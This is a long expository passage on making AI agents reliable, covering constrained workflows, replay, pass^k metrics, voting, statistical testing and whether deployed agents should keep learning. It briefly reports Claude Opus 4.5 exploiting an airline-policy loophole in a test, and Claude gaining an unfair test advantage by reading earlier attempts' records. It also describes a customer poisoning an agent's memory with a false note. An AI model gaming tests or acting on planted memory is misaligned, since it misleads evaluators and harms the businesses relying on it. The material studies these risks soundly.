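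The model's variability could defeat this protection. If the model rewrites the request and words the reason differently, the key calculated from the request changes, and the service treats the request as a new refund. The program should therefore save the original request and resend it, or calculate the key only from stable fields such as the order number.

### Measuring what the constraints do

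*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested several of these mechanisms on two invented tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 contract clauses. Both tasks have four stages in a fixed order. Two open-weight models ran each task 100 times, first without constraints and then with a state machine, one permitted tool per stage, validation of results and a limit on retries. A third version also checked the model's plan before it could use any tool. The table shows the percentage of runs whose complete record matched the most common one.

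| Model and task | No constraints | Fixed stages | Fixed stages and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, loans | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, contracts | 79 | 68 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-27B, loans | 42 | 55 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-27B, contracts | 56 | 38 | 100 |

Fixing the stages made the contract results less repeatable with both models. Dhage traced this to the plan the model wrote before starting. The model could word the plan freely, so a run that began with "Load Document" instead of "load_document" counted as different even if every later step was the same. In the third version, the model had to submit its plan as a list of stages and tools, and code rejected any plan that left the permitted route. The record then contained the standard list instead of the model's own wording.

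Part of the improvement therefore comes from changing what the record contains. In successful runs, the tool calls and results were already almost identical without constraints. The experiment shows that engineers should find out which part of a run varies before they constrain it, but it provides little evidence about tasks where agents take different routes.

The checked plan used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent. It made Qwen 14% to 25% faster but Gemma 41% to 47% slower, perhaps because Gemma needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan.

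### The controlled variation space

Mandl and colleagues would give the agent more freedom. In the controlled variation space they proposed in October 2026, the agent can take any route between two checkpoints, but all its output stays provisional until it passes an exit check whose conditions the agent can't change.

Their example is a coding agent that has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. Its work must meet seven conditions, including that the existing tests pass, the agent adds no unapproved software libraries, it doesn't edit the acceptance tests, and all changes stay in the payments folder. In one imagined run, the agent writes the validation itself and passes. In another, it uses an unapproved library and fails, even though the code may work. A third run, which produces differently structured code with the same behaviour, also passes.

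The conditions don't cover account numbers typed in lowercase, so one accepted version might allow them and another might reject them. Accepted versions can differ in any case the conditions don't cover.

The checkpoint has to come before any effect that the operator can't undo. A coding agent can rewrite an isolated copy of a program as often as it likes, but a refund agent needs a check before the money leaves. Mandl and colleagues suggest how much freedom to allow:

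| | Result easy to check | Result hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect reversible** | Wide freedom, with automatic acceptance | Acceptance, with sampling or later review |
| **Effect irreversible** | Narrow freedom, with a strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no model at all |

Existing coding agents put the boundary in different places. Anthropic's Claude Code checks individual actions as the agent attempts them. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't approve its own changes, so the main check is a review of the finished work. Nobody has measured which placement works better, and the controlled variation space has been proposed but not tested in experiments.

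### Record and replay

An auditor may ask in September why the shop paid a claim in March. Record and replay, a technique older than language models, lets the shop reconstruct the run. As *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) explains, most of a program's execution is deterministic, so a recorder only has to save the non-deterministic events. For an agent, these are mainly the model's replies and the tools' results.

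Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes how this works in an open-source system called ActiveGraph:

1. During the original run, the system calculates a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, from the full content of each request to the model. It saves the reply under that hash. It does the same for tools, using the tool's name and inputs.
2. During a replay, the agent's code runs again. When it reaches a request, the system calculates the hash and supplies the saved reply without calling the model or the tool.
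3. In strict mode, the system compares every event with the original log and stops at the first difference. This exposes hidden sources of variation, such as code that reads the clock.
4. In permissive mode, a request with no saved match goes to the live model. This happens, for example, when an engineer has edited the prompt.

An engineer can also branch off from an old run. For example, to test a different setting at step 150, they can replay the first 149 steps from the log and pay only for the new model calls after that.

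The shop can use stored replies to test changes to the code that processes them, but not changes to the prompt. If it corrects the code that calculates refunds, replaying March's cases with the stored replies shows exactly which payments would change. After editing the prompt, the shop needs new replies to see how the model responds, and several for each case because they vary.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a paper about a recorder for agents, describes rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as "a new experiment". *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes reporting how often a regenerated step leads to the same action instead of assuming it will.

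*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for a faithful replay from stored results. The task, starting state, code and settings must be the same. The agent's own code, though not the model, must be deterministic given the same inputs. The recording must include every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. Finally, the system must check that each stored result matches the request it answers.

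Recordings also copy customers' messages and sometimes passwords. The system in *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before it writes anything to storage.

### Replayable financial agents

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) asks what an agent must repeat to count as replayable. The paper distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and may get new data, from a controlled replay, in which the tools are frozen. For a controlled replay, the experimenter needs saved tool results and a rule for requests they don't cover, because the agent may ask for something different the second time.

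The current version of the study analyses 2,957 runs of two invented tasks: reviewing suspicious transactions and handling faulty financial data. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one also called the tool that alerts a person. The reverse also happened when another model used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

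These percentages depend on the number of runs. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer every time in 73% of three-run tests, but in only 43% of eight-run tests. Khatchadourian ran hosted models three times and local models eight times, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable. The current version of the paper drops a third task, whose data were inconsistent, and stress-test figures that were projections.

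*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, compared the tools' inputs and results as well as their names. Across repeated runs, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 reached the same decision 94% to 95% of the time, but these fuller paths matched only 45% to 52% of the time. In a separate test, two local models had to use the same four tools in every case. Their decisions, final texts and tool calls were identical across eight runs of each of the 99 usable cases. The fixed workflow probably helped, but the models and the task were also different.

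### A valid form can contain the wrong refund

Critics point out that an answer can follow the structure a schema requires and still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders. With an enforced schema, every output from the small model Gemma-2-2B was valid, but only 2% had the right meaning. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, also produced only valid outputs, and 81.3% of them were right. It scored 83.0% without enforcement.

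Supporters of fixed steps reply that code should check the content too. This works when the shop has the relevant facts. If the model reads "03/04" as 4 March, code can compare this with the delivery date in the order database and find the mistake. But code can't use a database to confirm that a customer's vague complaint means "damaged" and not "wrong item".

Another model could judge such cases, and Khatchadourian tried this with three versions of an agent in a simulated bank. The first had only structural checks in code. The second also asked a language model to approve each proposed change to an account, and the third used a service that chooses between fixed verdicts. The first version completed 121 of the 260 attempts with a known result, the second 81 of 263, and the third 70 of 263.

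Some of the lost tasks may have involved actions that the judges were right to stop, but the experiment can't show how many. In 67 of the 71 attempts that the second version abandoned after three refusals, however, every refusal came from a limit on input size, before the proposal reached the judging model. In a separate test against written rules, the fixed-verdict service almost always repeated its verdict but matched the rules only 54.5% of the time, so using a model as a check can add errors at the step meant to contain them.

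### Cases that nobody foresaw

Fixed steps also fail when a case doesn't fit them. Suppose a customer writes that her vase arrived chipped, but she would like to keep it and get a partial refund. The rules-only form offers only a full refund on return. The fixed workflow labels the complaint "damaged" and sends her a return label. An agent that chooses from approved actions can help if someone has included partial refunds. A free agent might work out a fair amount without that preparation, or it might refund too much.

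The usual answer is to pass unusual cases to a person. The workflow does this with anything labelled "other", and Mandl and colleagues recommend letting an agent stop and ask for review, because an agent that has to produce a result may guess. This works as long as unusual cases are rare. If half the complaints are labelled "other", the workflow doesn't save much labour.

Another approach is to let an agent find the steps and then fix them in place. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) converts records of an agent's runs into a workflow that calls a model only where necessary. The median cost of a run fell by a factor of about 98, from $0.002276 to $0.000023. Recording and converting the runs costs money up front, so the agent remains cheaper for a task that recurs only a few times.

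*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) reports on one organisation that spent eight months fixing the steps of workflows its agent had handled in production. Its costs fell by more than 70% while the volume of work doubled, though there was no control group. The agent still handled new kinds of cases. People reviewed the final logic of each workflow, and the organisation could return it to the agent if it had fixed the steps too early.

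Rules alone suit jobs with structured inputs and conditions that someone can write down, such as downloading reports from a stable website. A fixed workflow with model calls suits jobs where the steps are familiar but the input is messy language, as in most refund claims. Letting the model choose among approved actions suits jobs where the next step depends on the result of the last, such as a dispute in which the agent has to question the customer. An agent that chooses its own steps and actions is easiest to justify when nobody can list the steps beforehand but someone can check the result before it takes effect, as with code written in an isolated copy. The shop could combine these designs. A fixed workflow would pay small, clear claims, and an agent would handle the chipped vase claim, with a person approving its offers.

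## The case for accepting variation and measuring it

Even a tightly controlled refund agent varies within its limits. It may ask one customer for a photograph but not the next, or label the same ambiguous complaint "damaged" in one run and "wrong item" in another. Some engineers see no need to remove this variation. They would run the agent many times, count how often the result is acceptable, and decide from that whether to use it.

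### Many routes to the same refund

The engineer Steven Sklar used to object to writing software with AI because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026), he points out that programmers have always solved the same problem in different languages and with different designs. He now concludes that the method can vary as long as the result is exact.

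Testers who accept variation check what the agent achieved and mostly ignore how. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the tester didn't foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

Anthropic defines the result as the final state of the outside world. If an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the test checks the payment records for it. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks that the refund went through and the case is closed. It also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and send a confirmation. So even this approach requires a few steps that matter whatever the result.

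Judging an agent by its results still requires someone to decide what a good result is. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test expected. Anthropic counts this as a flaw in the test. An airline might disagree, as might a shop whose agent found loopholes in its refund policy.

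Huo and colleagues describe an agent's correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued" because many answers to the same request may be acceptable. A tester can't learn much from one run and needs to know what share of runs succeed.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

An average success rate conceals whether failures are scattered or always hit the same tasks. The measures pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed) separate these cases. To estimate them, a tester runs a task m times and counts the successes, c. Bjarnason and colleagues use these formulas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

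pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

The tester then averages each result over all the tasks. Suppose a task succeeds in nine of ten runs and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 126 of them avoid the failed one, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.5. Every choice includes a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1. A simpler method is to raise 0.9 to the fifth power, which gives 0.59, but this overstates pass^5 on average because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

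Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents, C and D. Agent C has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent D always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| Agent D | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In a month with 1,000 different claims, both agents would mishandle about 100. When Agent C fails, a second attempt usually succeeds, provided that something detects the failure. Running Agent D again doesn't help, but the shop can find out which claims it gets wrong, perhaps those for purchases made with gift vouchers, and send them to a person.

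The right measure depends on the use. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough, and pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same treatment every time. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, also prefer pass^k for critical work. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that program business software, runs every task five times and reports the share solved in all five. It leaves out pass@k because its intended users don't want to keep retrying.

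Real agents combine both patterns. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 31% in all three. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored the same on both measures for one type of task, so it solved each of those tasks either every time or never.

### 60,000 attempts at 500 programming problems

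Most published scores for agents come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested how far such scores can be trusted, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source programs. To fix each problem, an agent has to change the program's code, and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

The researchers tested three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools. The researchers wrote one, a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model. Each pairing ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at zero. This gave twelve set-ups, each of which attempted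 500 problems ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories containing 1.88 million tool calls.

The table shows the average percentage of problems solved, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
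| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, depending on the set-up. A developer who ran an agent only once could have published any score between the worst and the best. If a new version then scored 33% instead of 31%, the improvement might be luck.

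Setting the temperature to zero, which leaves rounding differences in place, didn't reduce the variation. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairings and rose in the other four, though ten runs are too few to measure it precisely.

The researchers also found the first token where two runs of the same problem differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth token at 0.6 and the 32nd at zero. Since a trajectory contains thousands of tokens, even the medians at temperature zero fall within roughly the first 1%.

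In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero had to change how the web framework Django splits long lists into pages. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem. A trivial difference in wording can precede opposite results, though many pairs of runs that diverge just as early both succeed.

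These models were well behind the best of their time. Anthropic's guide reports that leading models score above 80% on the same benchmark. Variation between runs tends to shrink as scores approach 100%, because there are few problems left that an agent solves only sometimes.

### When randomness improves the result

DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold, a far larger gap than chance would produce. Temperature did not affect Devstral-2, or Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, so the benefit of more randomness depends on the model.

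One possible reason is that some models get stuck when they always choose the most probable token. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to several models that reason at length before answering. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated a sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that had supplied its training examples looped in 4%. The models looped more often on harder problems, and raising the temperature removed most of the loops.

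Pipis and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the writer takes the next step of a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The correct next step differs from proof to proof, and a weak model can't tell it apart from four others, so it splits the 70% evenly among the five. Each gets 14%, and restating the fact becomes the most probable choice at 30%. At temperature zero, the model restates the fact, returns to the same choice and repeats itself. With sampling at temperature 1, it takes the correct step about one time in seven, which ends the loop.

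Sampling does not correct the model's poor knowledge of the next step. At higher temperatures the small models still wrote much longer answers than the larger one, and Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. They did not test DeepSWE-preview, but *GPTNT* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents. Pairs of agents cooperating in a bomb-defusal game kept repeating unproductive thoughts and actions at temperatures of 0.3 or below, and the researchers settled on 0.6 for every model.

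Variation also makes retries worthwhile. In R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five, but only 15.5% in all five. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the corresponding figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, so retries benefited even from the unwanted variation at that setting. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks that span several business programs. Taking the best of three attempts raised the average partial-progress score by about 8 points.

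These gains depend on being able to recognise the successful attempt. In a benchmark the scoring program does this, but a company needs its own check, such as a set of software tests. The attempts also have to be harmless, so the refund agent can draft five proposals and submit the best one, but it can't issue a refund on every attempt.

Engineers who want exact repeatability can still have this benefit, because a deterministic server can give each attempt its own seed.

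### Taking a vote

When nobody can check an answer directly, the program can ask the model several times and take the most common reply. If each reply is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and there are only two possible answers, the chance that a majority of k replies is correct is:

the sum, over every j greater than k ÷ 2, of C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

With p = 0.8 and five votes, this comes to 94%. With p = 0.4, it comes to 32%, which is worse than the 40% for a single reply.

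The most striking success of voting so far is MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would be expected to fail after about 100.

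MAKER gives each move to a separate call to the model, which sees only the information needed for that move. It keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes, and it throws away replies that are in the wrong format, because a badly formatted reply is more likely to contain other mistakes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the correct move is:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

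For p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of an error is about one in a million per move, so the system would finish the puzzle without a mistake about 34% of the time. A lead of four votes raises that to 99%. In the experiment, MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error, using a relatively small model.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because someone had already divided it into tiny steps, the program could compare answers to each step exactly, and the right answer was always the most likely one. A refund agent's decision on one claim has fewer of these advantages. Votes on the amount are easy to count, but the program would need another way to decide whether two differently worded replies to a customer mean the same thing.

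Voting fails when the model tends towards the same wrong answer. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied votes on plans for multi-step work. When Qwen3.5-9B generated plans in two different ways, both votes failed on 15 tasks, and the same wrong plan won both votes in 14 of them. With GPT-4o-mini, the same wrong plan won with both methods in only 5 of 22 tasks, so varying the method may help some models.

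The same problem affects models that mark other agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B judge nine times whether coding agents had met various criteria. The researchers then split the criteria by whether most of the nine judgements were right. On the 80.2% where most were right, a majority vote of seven was correct 99.6% of the time. On the rest, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine, since a majority of the nine was wrong by definition. This fall explains why the judge's overall accuracy first rose and then declined as the researchers added votes.

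Using different models has limited benefit because their mistakes overlap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured this overlap between open-weight models from different families and calculated how often the majority would be wrong in a committee of unlimited size. If each member is wrong 20% of the time, the majority would still be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time, depending on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

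### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new coding agent is 2 points better than the old one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of full benchmark runs each agent needs as follows:

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

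The median standard deviation in the experiment was 1.5 points. At that level of variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 ÷ 2)² = 8.8 runs per agent, which rounds up to nine. On 500 problems, that is 9,000 attempts across both agents. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number of runs to 36 per agent, while a 10-point improvement may be visible after one run per agent.

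Evaluating an agent can take fewer runs when its model is stronger. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents diagnose the causes of faults in computer systems, with three runs per case. With a weaker model, Luna, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, and a rival agent scored between 66% and 71%. A single run of each could have put either agent ahead. When the stronger model Sol replaced Luna, the share of cases solved in some runs but not all fell from about a third to 7–8%.

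Repeating the same problems doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Every run would give the same two-point gap, but another set of 100 questions could easily shift either score by five points, so the gap doesn't show which model is better in general. Similarly, the developer can use the nine-run calculation to learn only which agent is better at those 500 problems.

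Wang recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question, so that an unusually hard question counts against both. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the variation between runs. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models that score around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for a simple comparison to detect the difference. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs usually contributes more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so extra runs are often worthwhile.

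All these calculations assume the runs are independent. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage in some internal tests because it could read records left by earlier attempts. Leftover files or a shared shortage of memory can also make many runs succeed or fail together, so a hundred such runs may provide little more information than one.

### Tests for a system that varies

A conventional software test compares the output with one expected answer. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes such tests as often inadequate for language models. Testers have adapted several older techniques instead.

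In property-based testing, the tester writes down statements that must be true of every run, then generates many varied cases to look for one that breaks them. For the refund agent, these statements might be that no refund exceeds the price paid and that payments go only to the customer's account. The agent's questions and the wording of its replies can vary freely. A single violation fails the test, even if the agent performs well on average.

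Metamorphic testing checks relations between the results of related cases, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them. If a customer rewords a complaint without changing the facts, the refund should stay the same. If the broken lamp had cost twice as much, a full refund should double. In *LLMORPH*, Cho and Ruberto (2026) built a tool that generates the altered inputs automatically. They applied 36 such relations to three older models, including GPT-4, on language tasks such as those in standard benchmarks.

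A variable agent complicates this, because two runs may differ even when the complaint is identical. The shop would have to run each wording perhaps 20 times and compare the shares of claims paid. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines metamorphic relations with statistical tests for this reason. Relations also miss errors that affect both cases equally, so an agent that refuses every claim would pass the rewording test.

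The third technique is a tolerance band, a range of results that the tester accepts. For a single answer, the band allows for harmless differences. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the scoring program rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic's researchers fixed this and other faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

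The band for a whole set of runs allows for chance. Suppose the current refund agent succeeds 90% of the time, and the shop tests each new version on 200 claims. It expects 180 successes with a standard deviation of about four, so it might reject any version with fewer than 172. A version as good as the current one would fail this test about 3% of the time. A version that had fallen to 80% would pass about 2% of the time, but one that had fallen to 87% would pass about 70% of the time. The shop needs to test more claims to catch the smaller decline. Google advises developers to watch the pass rate over large batches and not to block a change because of a single noisy run.

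### Rare failures and the rule of three

Critics object that a high average success rate is not reassuring when a single mistake can be irreversible. Suppose the shop's agent can pay any amount and once sends $40,000 to a stranger instead of $40 to a customer. The agent could still have a 99.9% success rate, because this payment counts as one failure, the same as a refund that was a dollar short.

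Testing gives some assurance, but less than people tend to assume. If a harmful action occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after n runs with no harmful action, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

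| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Harmful actions in 10,000 claims, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even these limits hold only if the test claims resemble the real ones. Running one claim 300 times gives us a lot of information about how the agent handles that claim, but almost none about how it handles the others.

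Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are good evidence about common failures and very weak evidence about rare ones.

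Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence per run. Kaur imagines a test that provokes harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. For the refund agent, such a test might use claims written to make it overpay, such as a message that mentions a large sum from another order. However, it is hard to know whether a test actually separates safe agents from unsafe ones.

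Another approach is to deliberately make failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies models given extra training to write secure code. Two thousand runs of such a model typically contain no failures, which puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate but doesn't show whether the training helped. The method partly reverses the training's effect on the model's token scores until failures are frequent enough to count, then uses the results to estimate the failure rate with the training fully in effect. It requires access to the token scores, and its accuracy depends on that final calculation.

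A limit in code, such as the $100 cap on refunds, protects against unrecoverable payments better than any feasible number of test runs. The shop can then use its test runs to measure wrong refunds below $100, which happen often enough to count and are small enough to correct. Sklar also wants agents to carry out exact operations through tested, deterministic tools.

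## Should a deployed agent keep learning or be frozen?

A pass rate from 200 test claims describes the agent that the shop tested. If the agent writes itself notes as it works, a month later customers are dealing with a slightly different agent that nobody has tested. Some engineers therefore freeze an agent once it passes and change it only by releasing a new version. Others want it to learn from its cases, because otherwise it may repeat on its thousandth claim a mistake that a colleague corrected on its first.

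### The case for learning

Suppose one of the shop's couriers marks parcels as "delivered" when they reach a local depot. A customer reports a missing parcel, and the refund agent finds "delivered" in the order record and refuses the claim. An employee overturns the refusal. A frozen agent will probably keep refusing claims like this until somebody notices the pattern and changes its instructions.

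*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the normal condition of current agents. Their weights are fixed and their prompts have limited room, so they repeat errors and struggle with outdated information. The missing knowledge is often local, like the courier's habit, and no model developer could have supplied it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep information between tasks. Such agents can avoid redoing work and adapt to a particular customer or a company's coding conventions without anyone retraining the model.

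However, an agent can keep records without learning from them. An agent that copies all its old transcripts into the prompt may do worse, because irrelevant text crowds out the useful part. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore proposes measuring how much experience helps by testing the agent both with its accumulated memory and with that memory reset.

### The case for freezing

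An agent that forgets everything after each task is easier to make safe because, as Ding and colleagues explain, its designer can reason about one task at a time. If the current prompt contains nothing harmful and the agent has permission for its tool calls, it is behaving properly. That reasoning fails once the agent keeps notes. In March, a dishonest customer might write that "this shop accepts claims without a photo", and the agent might save this as a fact. In May, the note could influence how the agent handles another customer's claim, and a filter that inspects the May message would find nothing wrong with it.

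An agent's stored notes can do harm even when no one has tampered with them. A summary from months ago may override newer evidence because it matches the search better, and a stored permission may still work long after the person who gave it meant it to expire.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between two kinds of AI in aircraft: "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, and "learning AI", which continues to change. A developer can test a learned system before anyone flies with it. The agency considers it impossible to test every version of a learning system in advance, so the developer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The agency treats that as a research problem and warns that a learning system may learn the wrong lessons and become less safe than it was at the start.

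A frozen agent's experience can still be used to improve the next version. Under the FAA's approach, a designer may collect data from a system in service, train a new version and deploy it after new safety checks. The shop could likewise review its overturned refusals every month and release a corrected agent. Everyone in this debate wants the courier mistake fixed, but they disagree about whether the agent may apply the fix before a person has tested it.

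### One lesson, learnt four ways

How risky that is depends on where the agent stores the lesson.

The simplest place to store a lesson is a memory of past cases. After the courier claim, the agent writes a note: "Courier marked the parcel delivered, but it was at the depot. Colleague paid." When another claim about that courier arrives, the program searches the notes and adds the closest matches to the prompt. This changes the model's input but not the model itself. The agent can use the lesson only if the search finds the note, and as notes accumulate, this one may rank too low to reach the prompt.

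Alternatively, the agent can write a reusable skill, a procedure it saves and runs again, often as code. Here it might be a function that fetches the courier's signature record and reports whether anyone signed for the parcel. Code applies the lesson more consistently than a note does, but it keeps running after circumstances change. If the courier replaces signatures with photographs, the function will report every parcel as unsigned, and the agent may pay every claim.

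A rewritten workflow changes the steps the agent follows on every claim. For example, the agent might add a signature check before any refusal. This would catch the depot problem, but it would also slow down claims about couriers whose records are accurate and could interfere with steps unrelated to the original mistake.

Training can also change the model's weights. The shop adds the overturned refusal to a collection of corrected cases, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the corrected responses more probable. The model is then more likely to request a signature even with no note in the prompt. It may also do so for a different courier with the same habit, which a search for the first courier's name would miss. But it may give the word "delivered" too little weight and start paying dishonest claims.

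| Where the lesson is | Can people read it? | Can people remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Note in memory | Yes, if the memory consists of text | Yes, one note at a time, though summaries based on it may remain |
| Reusable skill | Yes, as code or written steps | Yes, unless other skills depend on it |
| Rewritten workflow | Yes, by comparing the old and new versions | Yes, by restoring the old version |
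| Changed weights | Hardly; people mostly have to test the model's behaviour | Usually only by restoring an earlier copy, which loses everything learnt since |

Some systems store memory as the model's internal activations instead of text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes these memories as hard to inspect or edit and tied to one model. Developers can confine new training to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can detach. This reduces the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities.

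Removing a lesson doesn't reverse what the agent did with it. To undo the courier note fully, the shop would have to delete the note, delete any summary or skill the agent derived from it, and find the refunds the agent paid because of it. It can find those refunds only if the agent recorded which notes it used for each decision. In the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it, and rollback was the rarest capability. Three of the four ways of learning are easy to undo in principle, but an operator shouldn't assume that an existing product can undo them.

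### Are notes enough?

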